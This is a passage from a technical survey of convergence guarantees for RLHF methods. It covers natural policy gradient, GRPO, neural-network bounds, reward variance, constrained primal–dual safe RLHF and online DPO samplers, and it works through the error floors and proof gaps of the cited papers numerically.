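For sequences, the relevant value is the expected future reward after a given token, including the regularisation term. The theorem by Cen and colleagues uses a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward k tokens later counts for γ^k as much. Let E_t be the largest error of the current policy's values relative to the optimal ones, and let δ be the largest error in estimating the current policy's values. At the largest step size the theorem allows, η = (1 − γ)/β, the argument amounts to

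E_{t+1} ≤ γ · E_t + 2γδ/(1 − γ).

Unrolling this as before gives

E_t ≤ γ^t · E_0 + 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a policy built on inaccurate value estimates loses reward at every later token. The other appears because the errors of successive updates add up.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per token and δ = 0.01, the floor is 1.8 at γ = 0.9, where values can reach 10. At γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 tokens, the floor is 198, which exceeds the maximum possible value of 100. RLHF on language models usually uses no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the bound infinite. A version for responses of fixed maximum length would presumably replace 1/(1 − γ) with the number of tokens.

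In general the floor contains the factor 1 + γ/(ηβ), so smaller steps make the bound worse. At γ = 0.9, the factor rises from 10 to 91 as ηβ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This looks like an artefact of the proof, which allows for a loss of up to 2δ/(1 − γ) at every step, even though a small step barely changes the policy. Cen and colleagues also combine their theorem with known results on value estimation to calculate how many samples it takes to learn a good policy. They call the resulting number "extremely crude", and it exceeds the known lower limit by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁵, or ten billion at γ = 0.99.

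The results so far assume a free parameter for every choice. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) covers policies that are log-linear in fixed features. Under conditions on the features and on coverage, it proves linear convergence up to a function-approximation error, which is a class error.

Language-model developers rarely use the natural gradient itself. They often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use the natural gradient in their theory and PPO in their experiments, and describe PPO as a heuristic approximation that scales better. The rates above therefore apply to PPO only by analogy.

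### The same pattern in non-linear GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to models whose users will later apply best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose some users want answers of 50 tokens and others want 150. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produces medium-length answers that suit neither group. Training on the reward after best-of-N selection produces a mixture of short and long answers, so each user can select one of the length they want.

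This objective is not linear in the policy's probabilities. Each iteration therefore replaces it by a linear approximation around the current policy, which amounts to giving every response a temporary reward r̃_t. The next policy maximises

E[r̃_t(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The last term keeps the new policy near the current one, making this a proximal update. For a given r̃_t, its exact solution is the natural-gradient update above with step size η/(1 + ηβ).

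With exact updates and η = 1/L, where L measures how strongly the objective curves, the regularised gap shrinks geometrically to zero. With inexact updates, Takakura and colleagues prove that the expected gap after T iterations is at most

(β/2) · KL(π_opt,β ‖ π_0) / [(1 + β/(2L))^T − 1] + 2(ε_sample + ε_solve)/β.

Here π_opt,β is the optimum of the regularised objective and π_0 is the starting policy. The first term vanishes as T grows, and the second is the floor. Both ε terms are mean squared errors, so the floor has the same form as δ²/(2β) in the simple case. The guarantee holds for a policy drawn at random from the run, with later policies more likely to be drawn, and not for the final policy.

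ε_sample is the error in the temporary rewards, which the algorithm estimates from M sampled responses. For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most N²(N − 1)²/M. For an ordinary expected reward, it is zero because the temporary reward is the reward itself. ε_solve measures how far each new policy is from solving its proximal problem. It includes both class error, when the model cannot represent the solution, and optimisation error, when training on that problem stops early, and the theorem gives no way to estimate it. Both terms depend on the worst response, so one response with a badly wrong probability can make the floor large.

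In one experiment, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with M = 8 and β = 0.0001. For N = 2, the bound on ε_sample is 0.5 and the resulting floor is 10,000, although the untrained model's gap is at most 1. Reducing that part of the floor to 0.1 would take 800,000 samples per prompt, or 800 if β were 0.1. The trained model still produced both short and long answers as intended, and the method also worked with N = 16, where the bound is far worse. The theorem is right about what can go wrong, but its worst-case constants are no guide to how many samples training needs.

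### Neural networks

Two analyses replace the free parameters by neural networks and add terms for the networks' size. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, study training in which the policy generates new responses for comparison as the reward model changes. They treat this as a two-level problem. The outer level fits the reward model to comparisons of the current policy's responses, and the inner level finds the best policy for that reward model. Their theorem bounds the square of the gap. Without the square, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most the sum of these terms:

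| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| 1/T | T updates of the reward model |
| 1/(σK) | K policy steps for each reward update |
| 1/(σ√n) | n samples for each policy step |
| 1/√B | B pairs of responses with preference labels |
| σ | A simpler problem that stands in for the two-level one |
| √ε_bias | A policy class that cannot follow the ideal update |
| ε_approx | A value network that cannot represent its target |
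| D^(7/2) · m^(−1/12) | Value networks of finite width m and depth D |

The first four terms shrink with more computation or data. Developers can choose σ, but a small σ increases the second and third terms. The last three terms form the error floor for a given architecture.

The term √ε_bias is the class error from the first section. Each policy step can change the policy only in the directions its parameters allow, and ε_bias is the mean square of the part of the ideal change that lies outside those directions. Similarly, ε_approx is the error for the value network, which has to represent an updated value function at every step. Both may be small for large networks.

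The width term, m^(−1/12), shrinks very slowly as the network's width m grows. Halving it requires a network 2¹² = 4,096 times as wide. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) has a similar term for two-layer networks, m^(−1/16), and halving that requires 65,536 times the width.

| Width m | m^(−1/12) | m^(−1/16) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
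| 1 million | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The dependence on depth is even worse. If the hidden constant is one, D^(7/2) · m^(−1/12) falls below 1 only when the width m exceeds D⁴², where D is the depth. A two-layer network would need about 4.4 trillion neurons per layer.

Two problems in the proof by Gaur and colleagues make even these figures too optimistic. The proof divides the inner-level errors by σ, but the final bound divides only the terms in K and n. The last three terms should also be divided by σ. If they sum to s, the corrected bound contains σ + s/σ, which has a minimum of 2√s at σ = √s. The width then enters as m^(−1/24), and halving that takes a network about 17 million times as wide. The proof also assumes that a policy's distance from the optimum in parameter space is at most proportional to its shortfall in reward. The proof relies on this assumption near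 the optimum, but it fails near a smooth interior maximum because the shortfall there shrinks with the square of the distance.

The gap in this theorem also differs from the reward gap because it concerns the average probability that the reward model assigns to the judges' actual choices. This average is highest when the model gives the more likely winner a probability of 100%. If judges prefer one answer 70% of the time, a prediction of 100% scores 0.70, while the correct prediction of 70% scores only 0.58. A gap of zero would therefore not mean that the model had learned the Bradley–Terry rewards. The inner level also has no KL penalty. The stated ε^(−7/2) samples make the squared gap at most ε, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 10 million samples with all constants set to one.

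Du and colleagues bound the reward gap of the policy. Their algorithm alternates between collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and taking T natural-gradient steps, with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Even with unlimited steps and data, the bound still includes the width term and a class error of 2√(|A| · ε_bias)/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of possible actions. ε_bias measures how poorly the value estimate that best fits the collected data predicts values on the states an optimal policy would visit, so it depends on the data's coverage of those states as well as on the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and γ = 0.99, ε_bias would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹² for the class error to fall below 0.1.

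The error terms that vanish with more data shrink slowly. The error from M comparisons falls like M^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The error from training the reward network falls like the inverse eighth root of the number of gradient steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

Widening the network also makes these other terms larger, and in practice no width makes the whole bound small. The analysis allows weights whose overall size grows like √m, so it must also allow reward differences of that order. Differences that large can make the outcome of a comparison nearly certain. Such comparisons provide little information, so the number needed grows exponentially in √m. With a width of 100 and the remaining constants set to one, offsetting this factor takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while the width term is still 0.75.

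The list of error sources in the two analyses carries over to real language models, but neither analysis gives a usable estimate for one. Both use networks that start from random weights. Du and colleagues approximate theirs by a linear model around those weights, and the width term partly measures the error of this approximation. RLHF starts from a pretrained model, and the bounds do not account for its useful features, which are the reason fine-tuning works at all. Gaur and colleagues ran no experiments, and Du and colleagues tested only the linear version of their algorithm, in an environment with 22 states and five actions. Each of the 110 state–action pairs had its own feature, so there was no class error to measure.

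### Slow training that looks like a floor

A reward curve can flatten before training reaches its error floor. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that progress can be very slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy usually produces. The paper measures this similarity by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt.

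For a policy with one logit per response and no KL penalty, the reason is short. The gradient for response y is π(y) · (r(y) − average reward). Squaring these entries and adding them up gives at most the reward variance, so the length of the gradient is at most the square root of the variance. A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. For language models that generate text token by token, the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

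(reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance here is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. Reducing it a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

The actual slowdown can be much greater than the minimum. In the two-response example without a KL penalty, raising the expected reward by 0.1 takes 0.8 units of time if the policy starts at 50/50. If it starts with a one in a thousand chance of picking the better response, the same gain takes 500 units, about 600 times as long. The theorem's formula gives a factor of only 6 for this case, where the initial variance is 250 times lower. The natural gradient slows down by a factor of 12, because it does not multiply each response's update by its probability. Both methods eventually reach the same policy, so the delay is an optimisation error and not a floor.

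Reward variance has little to do with accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give likely responses nearly equal rewards. For policies with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can take arbitrarily long, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise the true reward quickly if the model scores one good response much higher than all the others.

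They tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Because human judgements are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the rest to train the policy. The share of training pairs that came from the policy itself ranged from all to none across the five models. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of every response but compressed the differences between scores. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the policy three times with each, for six passes over the prompts.

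| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, even training on the true reward itself did worse than training on one of the learned models. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect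 accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the negative correlation for accuracy need not hold for other sets of models. The learned models lost their early advantage with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

High reward variance alone does not ensure the largest gains in true reward. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models. The reward model with the highest variance for every policy also had the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the policy, as the theory predicts, because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to give.

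The natural gradient would in theory fix the slow progress, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, that matrix has about 8 × 10¹⁸ entries. A simpler fix is to multiply all the rewards by a constant greater than one, which increases their variance. With a KL penalty, however, this also changes the optimal policy, because multiplying the rewards by any positive constant has the same effect on that policy as dividing β by the constant. A reward model that separates responses too weakly can therefore slow training and, at a fixed β, also increase the regularisation bias that remains at the end.

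## Adding safety constraints: primal–dual training

A reward model for helpfulness can give a high score to a clear answer to a dangerous question. Constrained RLHF therefore maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harmlessness. Since comparisons reveal only relative harm, judges also labelled each response as harmful or harmless. The cost model learned from these labels to put zero at the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

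Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. This constraint is much weaker, because nine responses with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants, including one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence.

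Let s(x, y) be a safety score, the negative of the cost. The task is to maximise the regularised objective J(π) while keeping E[s(x, y)] at or above zero. The standard method adds the limit to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ · E[s(x, y)].

The policy update increases L, and the multiplier update is λ ← max(0, λ − α · E[s(x, y)]), with step size α. While the policy breaks the limit, E[s] is negative and λ rises, which gives safety more weight. This joint training of policy and multiplier is called primal–dual training. (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead.)

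In a small example from Li and colleagues, a harmful response has reward 1 and safety score −0.7, and a harmless one has reward 0 and safety score 0.3. The limit allows the harmful response at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference policy gives it. With β = 0.05 and no limit, the optimal policy would almost always give the harmful response. At λ = 1, both responses have a combined reward of 0.3, so the optimal policy is the reference policy.

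The convergence guarantees below all need Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets the limit with a margin ξ > 0. The optimal multiplier is then at most the regularised reward lost by switching to that policy, divided by ξ. In the example, the policy that never gives the harmful response has a margin of 0.3, so the optimal λ is at most 1.06. If the margin is tiny, the optimal multiplier may be very large.

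### Why the last policy may not settle

The simplest problem of this kind is to choose x to maximise xy while choosing y to minimise it. Here x plays the part of the policy and y that of the multiplier, and the solution is x = y = 0. Updating both at once gives

x′ = x + αy, y′ = y − αx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + α², so the point spirals outwards. If the update of y uses the new x, the point circles the solution at a nearly constant distance. Extrapolation makes the point converge by replacing each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. The table shows the distance from the solution for α = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1.

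| Updates | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 | 145 |
| One after the other | about 1 | about 1 |
| Both at once, with extrapolation | 0.61 | 0.006 |

The average of the points can converge even when the points do not, because the average of points spread evenly around a circle is its centre. With simultaneous updates and α = 1/√T, the average x after T steps is within 2.65/√T of the solution. For T = 10,000 this bound is 0.027, even though the last point is 1.65 times as far from the solution as the first.

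For language models, using such an average means saving every policy from the run and picking one at random for each use. Suppose training swings between policies that give the harmful response 60% of the time and policies that never give it. The average may meet the 30% limit, but a developer who deploys the last model could get one that gives the harmful response at twice that rate. A guarantee for the last iterate avoids this problem.

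### The optimistic method

Li and colleagues build extrapolation into constrained RLHF. Their optimistic primal–dual method makes four updates in each iteration:

1. Predict the next policy with a natural-gradient step from the current policy, using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier from the current one, using the previous predicted policy.
3. Return to the current policy and take the actual step, using the new predicted multiplier.
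4. Return to the current multiplier and take the actual step, using the new predicted policy.

In their two-response example with a step size of 0.6, the optimistic method converges and standard updates do not. However, the KL penalty makes this problem more stable than the xy problem, and whether standard updates fail depends on the details. Approximating the updates as linear near the optimum gives the factor by which the error changes per iteration.

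| Updates | Step size | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.6 | 1.023 |
| Both at once | 0.1 | 0.999 |
| One after the other | 0.6 | 0.985 |
| Both at once, extrapolating only the multiplier | 0.6 | 0.987 |
| Full optimistic method | 0.6 | 0.94 |

Simultaneous updates diverge only for step sizes above about 0.24, and updating the policy first and then the multiplier is stable even at 0.6. The optimistic method is still the fastest of the five.

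For exact updates, Li and colleagues state a geometric last-iterate rate. The sum of KL(π* ‖ π_t) and the squared error in the multipliers shrinks in each iteration by the factor

ρ = max(3√m · R/(3√m · R + β), 50/63),

where π* is the optimal policy that meets the limits, m is the number of limits and R is the largest absolute reward or safety score. With m = R = 1, the bound halves every 21 iterations at β = 0.1 and every 208 at β = 0.01.

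This rate cannot be right in general. If we divide both safety scores in the example by 100, the limit still allows the harmful response 30% of the time, but λ must reach 100 to balance the rewards. With the theorem's step size, each iteration raises λ by at most 0.0023, so getting there from zero takes almost 43,000 iterations. According to the theorem, λ would be within 0.03 of its target after 1,000 iterations.

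The mistake is that the proof multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. The result implies that a multiplier must be optimal if it stops changing, but it may stop only because the current policy happens to meet the limit exactly. Convergence can still be geometric near the solution, as in the table, but the rate must depend on how strongly the policy and the multiplier affect each other. Lu and colleagues note that an earlier geometric rate for a single limit depends on constants that may be unbounded.

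### The smallest response probability

Li and colleagues also cover policies with trainable parameters and inexact updates. If each update misses the exact one by at most ε on average, their error floor is

(2/(1 − ρ)) · [(G + a · ln(1/p_min)) · √(2Cε/p_min) + a · (1 + 1/p_min) · Cε/p_min].

Here p_min is a lower bound on the probability that any allowed policy assigns to any response. C limits how much a change in the parameters alters the log-probabilities, G is the largest combined reward, and 1/a is the policy's step size. The doubtful ρ carries over into this formula, and the formula's dependence on p_min is a separate problem.

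With β = 0.1, a = 3.1, C = 1 and G = 2, a floor of 0.1 requires ε to be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, even if every response has a probability of at least 0.1. For language models, ε would have to be far smaller, because the analysis treats a whole response as one choice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Since the floor contains 1/p_min², ε would have to be below roughly 10⁻⁹⁴⁰. Even with only two possible tokens at each position, p_min would be 10⁻³⁰ or less. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a softmax never gives a token zero probability, but this does not make p_min large enough to be useful.

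The dependence is so severe because the analysis controls only the average error in the log-probabilities, so the whole error could fall on a response that one policy almost never gives and another gives often. If every log-probability were accurate to within ε, the same argument would leave only the factor ln(1/p_min), which is about 1,080 for the 100-token responses.

The proof also requires the set of allowed policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Neural networks generally do not satisfy this. The bound is on the distance from the best policy in the class, so any class error adds to the floor.

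Li and colleagues tested a simpler version on Alpaca-7B, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF and about 27,000 training prompts. They used PPO for the policy and extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient. The optimistic version ended with higher reward and safety scores than standard primal–dual training, but they had chosen large step sizes (5 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier) to make the standard method unstable. The experiment therefore shows that extrapolation works at large step sizes, but leaves open whether it beats a well-tuned standard method. The scores also came from the same two models used in training, so they would not show whether the policy had exploited those models' errors.

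### Human judgements without a reward model

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the reward and cost models. In each iteration, M judges compare the same pair of interactions, and the algorithm converts the share of votes into a reward difference, for example by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. Judges also rate single interactions as harmless or not, which provides the absolute cost level required to update the multiplier.

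After T iterations, the average reward shortfall and the violation of the limit by the average policy value are both at most of order

1/√T + L · √(log M/M) + γ^H/(1 − γ).

The algorithm cuts off each interaction at length H, and γ is the discount factor. There is no KL penalty and so no regularisation bias. The last two terms are the error floor, and they come from having few judges and from cutting interactions short. More iterations do not remove the judging error, because converting a noisy vote share into a reward difference gives a biased estimate.

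L is the largest slope of that conversion. At γ = 0.9, with rewards of up to 1 per step, reward differences can approach 10, which makes L about 22,000. If the hidden constant is one, bringing the judging term below 0.1 would then take over a trillion judges per comparison.

This guarantee applies to the average over iterations, so slack in one iteration can offset a violation in another. It also assumes that the conversion from rewards to vote shares is known, that the policy has a free parameter for every action in every state, and that interactions can start from any state. Each iteration needs comparisons for every state–action pair, which rules out language models. A second algorithm avoids this by comparing the current policy with a slightly perturbed copy. Its optimisation term is d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of state–action pairs. With d = 40, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about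 26 billion iterations, compared with 100 for the 1/√T term.

Liu and colleagues simulated both algorithms with 10 states, four actions and 16, 64 or 256 judges per query. The reward gap of the main algorithm fell quickly and then levelled off. Going from 16 to 64 judges lowered the plateau, but going to 256 barely lowered it further. The perturbation method was much slower and depended more on the number of judges.

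### Last-iterate rates for constrained decision processes

Lu and colleagues guarantee the quality of a single final policy by damping the oscillation instead of extrapolating. They add an entropy bonus of weight β to the policy's objective and a penalty (μ/2) · λ² on the multiplier. The penalty shrinks λ slightly at every update. In the xy problem with α = 0.1, each plain step increases the distance from the origin by 0.5%, so shrinking both variables by 1% per step makes the iterates spiral inwards.

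Damping also moves the solution, so β and μ have to be proportional to the target error ε. A smaller ε means weaker damping and smaller multiplier steps, and the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as a power of 1/ε. Convergence is slower than geometric, but the bound covers the reward gap on the original problem, including the regularisation bias. Li and colleagues' method keeps β fixed and approaches only the regularised optimum.

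The table leaves out constants and logarithms. A warm start means that the first policy is already close to optimal for the first multiplier.

| Policy steps per multiplier update | Evaluations | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve the policy problem accurately | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 1, with a warm start | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 | 10 million |
| 3, with a warm start | 1/ε^2.375 | 240 | 56,000 |

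One policy step can be enough because the multiplier λ changes slowly, which leaves the previous policy nearly optimal for the new multiplier. The natural gradient also converges quadratically near the optimum. After the last multiplier update, the algorithm fixes λ and optimises the policy once more to produce the policy for deployment.

These rates assume exact values and finitely many states and actions, but they hold with several constraints at once. Unlike most earlier last-iterate results, they do not require the starting distribution to cover every state. Lu and colleagues extend the 1/ε^3.5 rate to log-linear policies if the features can represent all the values to within order ε⁴. For a target error of 0.1, the allowed representation error is about 0.0001, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for an earlier method by the same group. In tests on small constrained problems, with settings tuned for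 every method, their method's reward gap and constraint violation approached zero faster than those of five earlier last-iterate methods.

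## Online DPO with noisy gradients and three ways of choosing response pairs

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, while online DPO draws new pairs of responses during training and asks a judge to compare them. Developers therefore have to choose which pairs to draw. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that a good choice can improve convergence from linear to quadratic if gradients are exact. With noisy gradients, their bound levels off at an error proportional to the noise.

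The analysis covers a single prompt with Y possible responses. The policy has one free logit per response, so there is no class error. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training starts at the reference policy. Each step is one gradient update, unlike in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), where each round of fresh comparisons ends with a full refit.

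### The error recursion

Let r̂(y) be the implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The error on a pair of responses is

δ(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] − [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)].

The pair error is zero for every pair only at the regularised optimum π_β. If no pair error exceeds δ, the regularised gap is at most δ²/(8β). For β = 0.1 and pair errors of at most 0.01, the gap is therefore at most 0.000125.

The DPO gradient depends on these errors only through the difference between the true and predicted win probabilities,

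Δ(y, y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)).

A gradient step of size η changes r̂(y) by ηβ² times the sum of w(y, y″) · Δ(y, y″) over all responses y″. The weight w is proportional to how often the sampler draws the pair. One factor of β comes from the gradient and the other from converting logits into implicit rewards. Subtracting the same expression for y′ gives

δ_{t+1}(y, y′) = δ_t(y, y′) − ηβ² · Σ_{y″} [w(y, y″) · Δ_t(y, y″) − w(y′, y″) · Δ_t(y′, y″)].

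For small errors, Δ is approximately σ′ · δ, where σ′(u) = σ(u) · σ(−u) is the slope of the sigmoid. If the sampler sets w = 1/σ′, the slope cancels and w · Δ equals δ plus a term of order δ². Each bracket then contains δ(y, y″) − δ(y′, y″), which is δ(y, y′) whatever y″ is. Adding up the Y brackets gives

δ_{t+1}(y, y′) = (1 − ηβ²Y) · δ_t(y, y′) + terms of order δ².

The step size η = 1/(β²Y) removes the linear term, so each step roughly squares the error.

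### Three samplers

A sampler can produce these weights because

1/σ′(u) = 2 + e^u + e^(−u).

The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses uniformly. The other two terms correspond to drawing one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). Shi, Zhou and Du compare three samplers:

- The uniform sampler gives every pair the weight 4.
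- The reward-guided sampler mixes the two kinds of draw and gives a pair the weight 1/σ′(r(y) − r(y′)). It requires the true reward, so it is only a theoretical benchmark.
- The policy-guided sampler replaces r by the implicit reward r̂, which the developer can compute.

The gradient is weak when one response almost always wins, because an error in the reward difference then barely changes the win probability. The guided samplers compensate by drawing such pairs more often. With rewards between 0 and 1, the adjustment is small, because the weight rises only from 4 for equal rewards to 5.1 for a difference of 1. At a difference of 5, the weight would be 150.

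Policy-guided sampling turns gradient descent into Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. The weights cancel the σ′ in the curvature, so the curvature is β²Y in every direction that matters. A step size of 1/(β²Y) therefore divides the gradient by the curvature.

### Convergence with exact gradients

With this step size, Shi, Zhou and Du prove the following bounds on every pair error after T steps.

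| Sampler | Bound | Steps until the bound is below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 9 |
| Reward-guided | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 3 |
| Policy-guided | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 4 |

The constants 0.5 and 0.611 in the two quadratic bounds come from dividing the sigmoid's largest curvature by its smallest slope during training. The smallest slope is lower for the policy-guided sampler because implicit reward differences can temporarily exceed 1.

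Part of the difference between the bounds comes from the proofs. All implicit rewards are zero at the start, so the uniform and policy-guided samplers take the same first step. But the error bound after that step is 0.214 in the uniform proof and 0.388 in the policy-guided proof. Using 0.214 in both reduces the step counts to 7 for uniform sampling and 3 for policy-guided sampling.

To show that uniform sampling really is slower in the long run, Shi, Zhou and Du use three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1. The errors can then vary in two independent directions. Under uniform sampling, these shrink at different rates because the sigmoid has a different slope for each pair. A step size that cancels the linear term in one direction leaves it in the other, so convergence stays linear. (With two responses there is only one direction, and a well-chosen step size could cancel it.)

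Running the recursion on this example from a uniform reference policy gives the largest pair error after each step:

| Steps | Uniform | Reward-guided | Policy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.00000007 |

All three samplers get below 0.01 in two steps. The quadratic rate matters only for much smaller errors, and noise usually hides those.

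### The noise floor

In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of comparisons, which introduces noise. Shi, Zhou and Du use σ for both the size of this noise and the sigmoid. Below, σ without an argument denotes the size of the noise. At the step size above, it is roughly the size of the random error that one update adds to each response's implicit reward.

For σ below 1/576, the root-mean-square error of every pair is provably at most 14σ after about log₂(1/σ) steps. At σ = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after nine steps. The proof bounds the error after T steps by 12σ + 2^(−T), which guarantees only linear convergence to the error floor, although the same samplers converge quadratically without noise.

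The theorem covers the reward-guided sampler and a modified version of the policy-guided one. True reward differences never exceed 1, but noise can push implicit differences above that, and the unmodified policy-guided sampler would then draw those pairs too often. The modified version rejects some of them, for example 59% of the guided draws with an implicit difference of 2.

The constant 14 is loose. A full step cancels the linear term and so removes most of the noise from earlier steps. The remaining noise comes mainly from the last update, which contributes at most about 2σ to a pair error.

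The limit on σ is more restrictive. Near the optimum, averaging m comparisons per step makes σ about √(2(Y − 1)/m). With ten possible responses (Y = 10), getting σ below 1/576 takes about six million comparisons per step.

Developers can instead take smaller steps, which average the noise over time. But with a step size of c/(β²Y) and c below 1, the linear term no longer cancels, so the guided samplers also converge linearly, and each step multiplies their error by 1 − c. Near the optimum, the uniform sampler multiplies its error by at most 1 − 0.79c per step if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it needs at most about 27% more steps when c is small. The guided samplers have a larger advantage if rewards vary more. Shi, Zhou and Du simulated 20 responses with rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, where the highest and lowest rewards typically differ by 3.7, and the guided samplers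 remained ahead with noisy gradients.

Shi, Zhou and Du leave a noisy-gradient bound for uniform sampling as an open problem. Their linear rate relies on a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope, and noise can push the implicit rewards so far apart that the slope almost vanishes. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the closest later result in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, but it does not solve this problem. They draw one random pair per step and prove that the expected squared error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/Y each time. However, they use exact win probabilities as labels and the ideal step size for each pair, which depends on the unknown reward. The only randomness is in the choice of pair, and its effect disappears at the optimum, so the error has no floor.

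Huang and colleagues also show that always choosing the pair with the largest error improves the factor to 1 − 2/Y. With ten responses, cutting the error a hundredfold takes at most 42 steps with this rule, compared with about 88 for random pairs.

### Results with language models

A language model cannot sample uniformly from all possible responses, because almost all of them are gibberish. In their experiments, Shi, Zhou and Du therefore replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy π. In some pairs, both responses come from π. In the others, one comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) · π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) · π_ref^(1/2). They approximate these two distributions by mixing the logits of π and π_ref at each token.

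The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with prompts from Safe-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with prompts from Iterative-Prompt, with 10,000 prompts for each model. Training ran for three rounds, with the second and third repeated using three random seeds. The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after the third round, with standard deviations across seeds.

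| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Policy-guided mixture | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The paper emphasises gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points over the first row, but most of each gain comes from using the current policy at all. The gains over the second row, which Shi, Zhou and Du treat as the practical version of uniform sampling, are 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain is well within the variation between seeds.

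The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the win rates measure how well each method fits that model and may not reflect human preferences. The labels were the model's win probabilities rather than single random votes, which removes much of the noise the theory is about.

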